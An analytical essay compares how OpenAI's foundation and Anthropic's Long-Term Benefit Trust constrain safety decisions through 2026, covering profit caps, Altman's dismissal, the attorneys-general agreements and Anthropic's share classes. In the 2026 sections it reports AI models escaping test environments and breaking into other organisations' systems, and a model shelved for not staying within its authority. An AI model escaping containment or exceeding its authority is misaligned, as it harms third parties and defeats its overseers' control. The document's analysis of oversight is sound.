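Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so nobody could own shares in it or take its profits. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's best-known cautious decision of that period was to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, when it announced the program in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news and spam, and released it nine months later. GPT-2 had little commercial value, so the delay cost almost nothing. Researchers with the same worries might have done the same at an ordinary company, though investors waiting for a return might have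 objected.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a potentially more expensive promise, to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. Directors who answer to shareholders could hardly promise that. But OpenAI has not acted on the promise so far, so it is not yet an example of ownership form changing a decision.

The nonprofit form had its clearest effect on OpenAI's finances. The founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors gave only about $130 million. OpenAI's leaders thought they would need billions to train larger models, and a nonprofit can't sell shares to raise money. The founders discussed creating a for-profit company in 2017 but couldn't agree on who would control it, and Musk left the board early the next year.

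### How the profit cap worked

In 2019 the remaining leaders created a for-profit subsidiary. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has always controlled it. Investors could receive profits only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, which was 100 for the first investors. Any excess was to go to the nonprofit.

An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get only what the stake earned above that. If the stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get $2 billion.

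Until he reached the cap, an investor gained as much from each extra dollar as an ordinary shareholder would. The cap could change what he wanted the company to do only if very large profits were a realistic prospect. Suppose the company can either test a product for another year, in which case his stake will earn $600 million for certain, or release it now, with equal chances of earning $3 billion or nothing.

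| | Test for another year | Release now (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Investor without a cap | $600 million | $1.5 billion |
| Investor with a cap | $600 million | $500 million |
| Nonprofit's share of the excess | $0 | $1 billion |

The cap gives the investor a reason to prefer testing. But it also moves the financial incentive to hurry from him to the nonprofit, which gets nothing from his stake if the company is careful and $1 billion on average if it hurries. The arrangement therefore relied on directors who couldn't keep that money for themselves and who cared more about the mission than about the size of their charity's budget.

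It is hard to find a decision that the cap changed. OpenAI was still losing money when it abolished the cap in 2025, so there was no excess profit to pass on. OpenAI had said it expected later investors to accept lower multiples, but it never disclosed the details, as *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out. The statement is by Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure.

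The subsidiary solved OpenAI's funding problem. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. In return it received rights to OpenAI's technology, except for AGI, which OpenAI reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They didn't need anyone's permission. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Unlike investors in a shareholder company, OpenAI's investors had no right to replace the directors.

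Microsoft and OpenAI's employees did have other ways to put pressure on the directors. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to join him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them held a share in the subsidiary's future profits and were about to sell part of it to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Within five days the directors agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

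The staff had motives besides money. Some admired Altman, and the directors explained their decision so poorly that even neutral employees had little reason to support them. The outcome fits Glaeser's theory that nonprofits tend to follow the wishes of their senior staff, though he expected boards to give way gradually, on matters like teaching loads. OpenAI's staff had unusual power because, unlike Hershey's workers, they could take most of their organisation's value with them if they left.

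The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and reported in March 2024, though OpenAI published only a summary. The firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him.

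Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

If the review is right, the dismissal showed that the directors could not enforce a decision that staff and investors opposed. It did not show whether a nonprofit would put safety ahead of profit. If Toner is right, the board also had a more basic problem, because directors can't delay a product they don't know about. The two accounts overlap more than they conflict, since directors who think their chief executive is hiding things have lost trust in him, whatever he is hiding.

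OpenAI's nonprofit form still gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware power over what it did after the November 2023 board dispute. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least that month, which fairly describes who won the dispute but understates the importance of the legal form.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

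Investors who had seen a nonprofit board dismiss the chief executive wanted a more conventional company. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion and reportedly gained the right to ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A later investment of up to $40 billion, led by Japan's SoftBank, could shrink to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned, so it could not easily refuse these terms.

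In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have owned some of the company's shares but would no longer have controlled it.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review in October. Under Delaware law, she represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI gave up the plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

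OpenAI's account is similar but milder. In *Built to benefit everyone*, its chairman, Taylor (2025), writes that nearly a year of constructive dialogue with the two offices led OpenAI to make several changes.

Musk was also suing to stop the restructuring, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes a coalition of more than 60 organisations that campaigned to protect the charity's assets. But the attorneys general had the strongest legal powers over a charity, which they would not have had over an ordinary company. This is the clearest case in OpenAI's history of ownership form changing a major decision. As at Hershey, the charity's own directors had wanted the opposite.

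The attorneys general also affected how much the nonprofit received. In January 2025 the press reported that it might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. The next month a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. The nonprofit ended up with shares worth about $130 billion, although part of the increase came from the company's rising value. California's Blue Cross plan also gave up far more than it first offered.

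It is difficult to say whether $130 billion was a fair price. The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps. That right might have been worth very little, or more than everything else put together. Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation without knowing the caps.

### The agreements with the attorneys general

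OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, a change in its share structure, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group. The table below, based on a comparison by Not For Private Gain, shows what changed.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over the management of the business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
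| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | On safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Not capped | Not capped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

Most of the nonprofit's remaining powers appear in a six-page agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) the day before. Delaware obtained nearly identical commitments.

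The foundation controls the board through special shares, called Class N. While it holds them, only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell most of the business or give other shareholders a vote in electing directors. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Orson Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) points out that the foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and keep control, because these powers are separate from its ordinary shares. It would then have no financial reason to rush a product.

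The foundation's control has limits. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the recapitalisation closed, they would have needed about 90% of their votes to outvote the foundation, and the foundation could then have chosen the replacements. The greater danger is that the foundation chooses to give up its Class N shares, because the agreement leaves that decision to its own board. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice of changes such as a transfer of control. He can then investigate at the foundation's expense and go to court.

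The agreement also requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, whereas directors of a PBC would normally balance it against shareholders' returns. A director deciding whether to test a product for another year could therefore not lawfully treat the lost sales as a reason against the delay.

However, the agreement doesn't define "safety and security". The term clearly covers releasing an untested model, but it is less clear whether it covers the budget for safety research, lobbying against a safety law, or a contract with the military. If the directors treat those as ordinary business, they may balance the mission against profit. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a director who wants to release a product early can argue, perhaps sincerely, that delay would harm humanity by letting a less careful rival take the lead.

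The third protection is the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require additional precautions or halt a release, even when the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. The agreement also requires the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. Neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers is public.

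The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. This should make it harder to surprise the nonprofit with a product launch, as Toner says happened with ChatGPT.

Some of the other commitments reflect more local concerns. The first is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the introduction mentions jobs and tax revenue. The attorney general in the Hershey case also had voters to think about. Here, though, the local commitments seem to do little harm to the mission.

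*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published a year later, says that OpenAI quietly dropped safety from its mission. The short mission statement in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 does lack the word "safely", which earlier returns included. But a summary on a tax form doesn't determine the directors' duties. Under the California agreement, the mission remains the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the attorneys general reviewed.

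### A charity with $167 billion at stake

The foundation now has both of the reasons Eldar and Ørberg give for a charity to control a company. It wants the business to serve a purpose, and it wants income. Taylor presents these aims as compatible, because a more successful company gives the foundation more money for its charitable work.

They can also conflict. With a 26% stake, the foundation loses $2.6 billion on paper if a delay reduces the company's value by $10 billion. It also has a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The directors can't keep any of the money, so they have weaker financial incentives than a shareholder. But directors who want to cure diseases may be as tempted by an additional $2.6 billion for medical research as they would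 be by a bonus.

At the end of 2025, the foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The rights presumably include the warrant, whose value OpenAI had not disclosed when it restructured. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of those holdings, although it had owned most of them for only two months. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

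### Two formal delays

Musk's lawsuit provides the best evidence that the committee has used its powers. Musk, who had donated tens of millions of dollars, accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the charity's purpose. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026 but did not undo the restructuring, and the foundation still controlled the company at the end of the year.

Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, according to a transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026). He said that its requests for more information before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

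Kolter testified under oath and was in the best position to know, and his testimony shows that the committee has real power. But it is hard to interpret, because he did not explain which models were late, by how long or why. He had chaired the committee since 2024, so one or both delays may have happened before the restructuring. A shareholder company can also have a safety committee, and its managers might accept a short delay to avoid a scandal.

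The lack of resistance is ambiguous too. Managers may respect the committee too much to argue, or the committee may ask only for delays that managers would have accepted anyway. A long delay that managers opposed and that cost the company a large sale would be much stronger evidence that nonprofit control matters.

### Nine directors on both boards

The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but this power is less useful when the two boards share most of their members. By October 2026, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. If those nine ran the company recklessly, the foundation could replace them only if some of them voted to dismiss themselves or their colleagues.

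The agreement relies partly on training. Directors who sit on both boards must attend an annual course on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer teaches it with outside lawyers. The course may remind directors that the mission comes first on safety, but it can't give them the outside view of the company that Hansmann and Thomsen recommend for foundation directors.

In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give out grants, and had not appointed a chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

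The committee may have help that hasn't been made public. The company must provide the foundation with the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board has the final word if the two disagree. But a committee that depends on the company's employees for information is less able to check them than one with its own experts.

*OpenAI Report Card* describes another problem, that people who can't take a nonprofit's profits may still gain from its contracts. It cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, whose shareholders include Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo. It also says that Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These holdings don't prove that any of the three influenced a contract, and executives of shareholder-owned companies can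 have similar conflicts. But because of them, the legal bar on paying out a nonprofit's surplus removes only part of the personal gain from OpenAI's growth.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Within a year of the restructuring, the foundation had to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on AI standards. He joined the safety committee. According to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), he can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

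Christiano is an unusual choice for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stressed that these were subjective guesses. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

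*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment was a publicity move, since it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety record. The timing fits, but OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone less outspoken. The attorneys general used charity law to create the seat, so ownership form is part of the reason he has it. He may not change any decisions, though, since nine of the foundation's directors also owe duties to the company.

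### Pauses and postponements in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented the breach, and questions whether the company was putting the mission first. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs.

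The breach on its own is weak evidence about ownership, because models from Anthropic and Meta, which have different owners, also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It suggests that the power to halt a release is not enough protection, since these models were still being tested. The committee also has authority over development, but it can use that authority only if someone tells it what is happening.

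OpenAI then made several costly decisions. In August it slowed its training of new models while it added safeguards, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

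All of these look like the decisions a safety-minded nonprofit would want. But OpenAI announced the pauses as the company's own, and it isn't clear who decided on them or who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, says that "we" paused in September "at a real competitive cost". "We" could mean the managers, the company's directors or the committee.

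The pause probably cost OpenAI money, though how much is uncertain. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly results were nearly 20% below internal projections. The pause may have contributed, but so may stronger competition or weaker demand.

An ordinary company might also have paused after such a public failure. Customers and regulators were watching, and a second breach could have done more harm than losing a few weeks of training. Several rivals slowed down or delayed models in the same months. People who believe nonprofit control matters can reply that OpenAI's directors were forbidden to weigh shareholders' losses in these decisions. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know whether anyone inside OpenAI wanted to continue and, if so, who overruled them.

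OpenAI's decision to postpone selling shares to the public seems to have had more to do with business. It filed the paperwork in June 2026 but now plans to sell the shares in 2027. According to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*, Brockman said the company wanted to go public "when it's the right time for us", and he did not mention the foundation. The company had raised less than half of the $30 billion it first sought from private investors, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.4 trillion it had hoped for.

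A public sale would bring in many more shareholders with an interest in quick profits. They could not elect directors while the foundation held its Class N shares, just as OpenAI's investors had no vote in November 2023. But they could sell their shares if they disliked a delay, and a falling price would make it harder for OpenAI to raise money.

### Supervision by outsiders

California's attorney general has used his powers more actively than charity regulators generally do. His office confirmed to Bracy's coalition that it was investigating OpenAI, and in September 2026 it announced that it was investigating the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, has demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission's powers don't depend on a charity owning the company, so only the attorney general's supervision counts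 in favour of the nonprofit form.

OpenAI has also begun to let outside experts assess its models from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four organisations would examine the models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring. Any developer could do the same, whoever owned it. If the experts can publish what they find, outsiders will be able to verify safety more easily, and the choice of owner should matter less.

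Little is public about how the foundation supervises the company. Under the agreement with California, the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September, and there was still no sign of it in early December. The group had asked OpenAI to include in the report the dates of the committee's delays, the reasons for them and the number of staff who work for the committee.

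## Anthropic: a public benefit corporation with a trust that elects directors

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up the company, which develops the Claude models, as a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic was never a nonprofit and could sell shares from the start, so it didn't have to change its legal form to raise money, whereas OpenAI did.

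Anthropic's founders didn't think PBC status was enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) explains that the law lets a PBC's directors consider the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore still have to please stockholders. So Anthropic created a stockholder with no interest in profit and let it elect most of the board.

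### A stockholder with no money at stake

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. They elect and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors through a special stock called Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the trust as a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of particular beneficiaries.

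The trustees must make sure that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, but this duty doesn't require putting safety first. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, whereas an Anthropic director deciding whether to test a model for another year may lawfully consider the lost sales.

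The trust is one part of a complicated structure, which Anthropic described in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but no more than 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
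| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's charitable fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The founders choose the other three directors, because electing them is a general matter. Their share of the votes is much larger than their financial stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for the seven founders that total about 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company.

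Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of his or her shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If delaying a model reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, each founder would lose about $140 million on paper, but only about $30 million of that would come from shares he or she planned to keep. The trustees would lose nothing. The pledge weakens the founders' financial incentive to avoid delays, but $30 million is still a reason to hurry, and a founder with plans for the $110 million he or she would have given away may care about losing that too.

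### Who chooses the trustees and who can overrule them

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust's power also depends on how easily others can take it away. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust. The trustees can agree a change with the stockholders, and until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, they could also agree one with the company's directors. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees. Anthropic included this last route because the trust was an experiment that might go wrong, and planned to raise the required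 majority over time. Longterm Wiki, a site that checks its claims with AI, gives the threshold as 85% of the votes from November 2025 in its page *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. For the two years before that, it gives either 75% of the votes or separate majorities of the founders' and investors' shares.

Critics pointed to this route early. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was slightly more reassuring. It found that changing the trust's rights in the company's charter also required the approval of 75% of the board. That is six votes on a board of seven, so any two of the trust's four directors could block a change. But the trust also has a separate agreement, which Anthropic had not published as of early October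 2026.

Fortune (2026) called the stockholders' power a "kill switch". OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, can lose control of the company only if its own board gives it up. The paper that Fortune was covering still favoured Anthropic's design over OpenAI's.

The stock market listing seems to have made the founders and employees the main threat to the trust's power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus for his newsletter thezvi, concludes that the two groups together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes presumably come from their Class E shares, which Anthropic hands out almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. Employees who have given up part of their claim on the profits should be less eager for quick returns than outside investors. But they also work for the founders, so they may do little to restrain them.

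The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been left in their joint company for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four can currently do so. If only three remained, two people could presumably control the share. If the founders can't agree, its votes are divided in the same way as the public's.

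The employees' Class E shares end at the same time, while the trust's share has no end date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, which would make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace them quickly. The trustees would therefore have most power after the founders had gone. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If he is right, the founders will make the decisions the trust was designed for.

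### Delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that is probably safe, and six more months of testing would remove most of the doubt. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could delay the release himself. If he wanted to release the model without the extra testing, the four directors elected by the trust could outvote the other three and order him to wait. They could also replace him if he refused.

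The trustees can't do either. NDTV Profit notes that the prospectus gives them no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. If they wanted a delay and their directors didn't, they would have to replace those directors with others who agreed, which might take longer than the six months of testing.

Anthropic's board has less explicit authority over a release than the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, which has a written power to halt one. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board about a release. But a board can normally overrule its managers, and in 2023 Anthropic expected its directors to make the most important decisions about powerful AI.

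The founders could not reverse the delay through an ordinary shareholder vote, because their 50.1% doesn't let them remove the trust's directors. They would have to persuade enough employees to help them overrule the trust. Public investors could not reverse the delay at all.

This assumes that the trust has filled its four seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who had studied the charter then in force, reports that one was empty in early October 2026. Under that charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so three trust-elected directors who wanted a delay could have lost a three-three vote to him, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president) and the investors' director.

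Shareholders who thought the directors had struck the wrong balance could sue. While Anthropic was private, that required 2% of its shares, which would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported before the listing. Now that the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough. The lower threshold helps investors who think a delay is too expensive, and also people who think a release is reckless, since a small group of them could afford the shares. Neither group would win easily, because the law gives a PBC's directors so much discretion.

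The company, and stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, can also go to court to make the trustees follow the trust's rules. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public or an attorney general. This differs considerably from Hershey and OpenAI, where attorneys general stepped in to keep a charity in control. If Anthropic's founders and employees decided to overrule the trust, it's not clear that any public official could object on the same grounds.

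### Four seats and several vacancies

Board appointments are the only decisions that are clearly the trust's own. Its appointees include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. loops infers that the trust also chose Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, because nobody else could have filled that seat. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as the trust's choice. Anthropic's announcements should make clear which directors the trust elected.

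In 2023 Anthropic promised that directors appointed by the trust would make up a majority of its board within four years. Under the charter, the trust would gain the right to a majority in May 2027 or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Longterm Wiki's dates imply that the trust gained this right in November 2024. But Anthropic didn't announce that trust-appointed directors had become a majority until 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned less than six weeks later, and his seat was the one still empty in October.

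There were similar gaps in 2024, when *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* criticised the trust for not replacing two departed trustees or filling a vacant seat on the board. Finding good candidates without conflicts of interest takes time, and Anthropic met its own deadline. But trustees who expected to need their majority soon would have had a strong reason to fill the seats faster.

The appointments are also weak evidence that the trust changed how Anthropic behaves, since Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell are the kind of people ordinary shareholders elect, though Narasimhan comes from an industry that tests its products for years before selling them. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so if the trust chose Liddell, it put both of the committee's members on the board.

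### The pledge to pause and the pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were not ready, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Jared Kaplan, a founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change by telling TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that a company that pauses alone lets developers with weaker protections take the lead. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, largely agreed. It pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and thought an honest policy was better than a promise nobody would keep. But it warned that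 many companies had modelled their own policies on Anthropic's.

Kaplan, a founder, defended this decision for reasons that were partly commercial and partly about safety. These are hard to separate, because a company that sincerely thinks it is the most careful developer will conclude that its success makes the world safer. The trustees may have agreed with him, but either way, the structure did not keep the pledge in place once Anthropic's leaders considered its drawbacks too great.

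In August 2026 Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside cyber-security testing. Its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so a company under any form of ownership would have had reason to stop. OpenAI also paused some training that month. The halts would be evidence that the trust affects decisions if its directors had insisted on them against the managers' wishes, but their timing is also consistent with managers wanting to avoid another break-in.

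The following month Amodei called on AI developers to slow down together, and committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own, but it treats a slower pace as something the whole industry would have to adopt. Mowshowitz finds the same division in the prospectus. Any credit for the evaluators belongs to Amodei, a founder and the chief executive. OpenAI has since made the same commitment, so a developer evidently doesn't need a trust to do so.

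### What the prospectus warns investors about

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at shareholders' expense. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning that the company's decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". These warnings don't show that Anthropic has given anything up. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because investors who lose money may sue over one they left out.

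The warnings could still make it harder for investors who bought shares after reading them to complain about a delay. The warnings may also put off investors who care only about profit, leaving Anthropic with more patient shareholders.

Other parts of the prospectus suggest the opposite. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A board that believes this will find it very hard to approve a long delay.

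The trust protects Anthropic's directors from impatient shareholders, but not from the pressure to pay for computing. Anthropic has promised to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, and it can't cancel most of the contracts. That averages between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Google and Amazon can't vote their Class N shares, but Anthropic owes each of them more than $100 billion for computing, even if it doesn't use it.

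Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay its cloud bills for two or three years. It could afford to hold back a model for six months if its directors thought the danger was serious. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

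### A hostile bid and a disagreement with the founders

The structure most clearly protects Anthropic against a takeover. In an interview with ABC News, law professor Stavros Gadinis compares it with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so in Gadinis's view its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he would run it badly. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, could consider what a buyer would do with the company's models, and the buyer couldn't replace them by purchasing every share on the market. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

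The trust is also more separate from Anthropic than OpenAI's foundation is from OpenAI. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board, whereas none of the trust's four trustees in October 2026 sat on Anthropic's. Hansmann and Thomsen recommend this kind of distance. It can leave trustees badly informed, but they have a broad right to ask Anthropic for information and resources. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' secrets, but it must tell the trustees in advance about some major steps. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

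One argument for the founders' power is that the seven have stayed together for more than five years and have pledged most of their shares to charity. They may also care more about the dangers of AI than any shareholder would. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, Anthropic relies heavily on the founders' consciences, and the special share keeps them in charge. If they are as careful as they claim, the arrangement could work well. But the founders would then be the reason Anthropic was careful, and they might have run an ordinary company the same way.

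If the founders are wrong or reckless, much depends on whether the trustees would oppose them, and the founders already have some influence over who the trustees and directors are. The trustees must consult Amodei about new trustees, and his sister, also a founder, sits on the board's nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board. The trust was meant to provide independent oversight, but its control of the board allows a founder to help select directors.

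Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI. In October 2026, only one of the first five was still there, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had left and has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The newer trustees were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

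Before Stubbs joined, Kingston thought the trustees were well suited to judge AI's effects on foreign policy and the economy, but less suited to judge the danger of losing control of AI. He added that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning about that danger. Mowshowitz says the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its trustees may be able to notice a conflict of interest or a dishonest chief executive, but they are less likely to notice when Anthropic's own researchers mistakenly tell them a model is safe.

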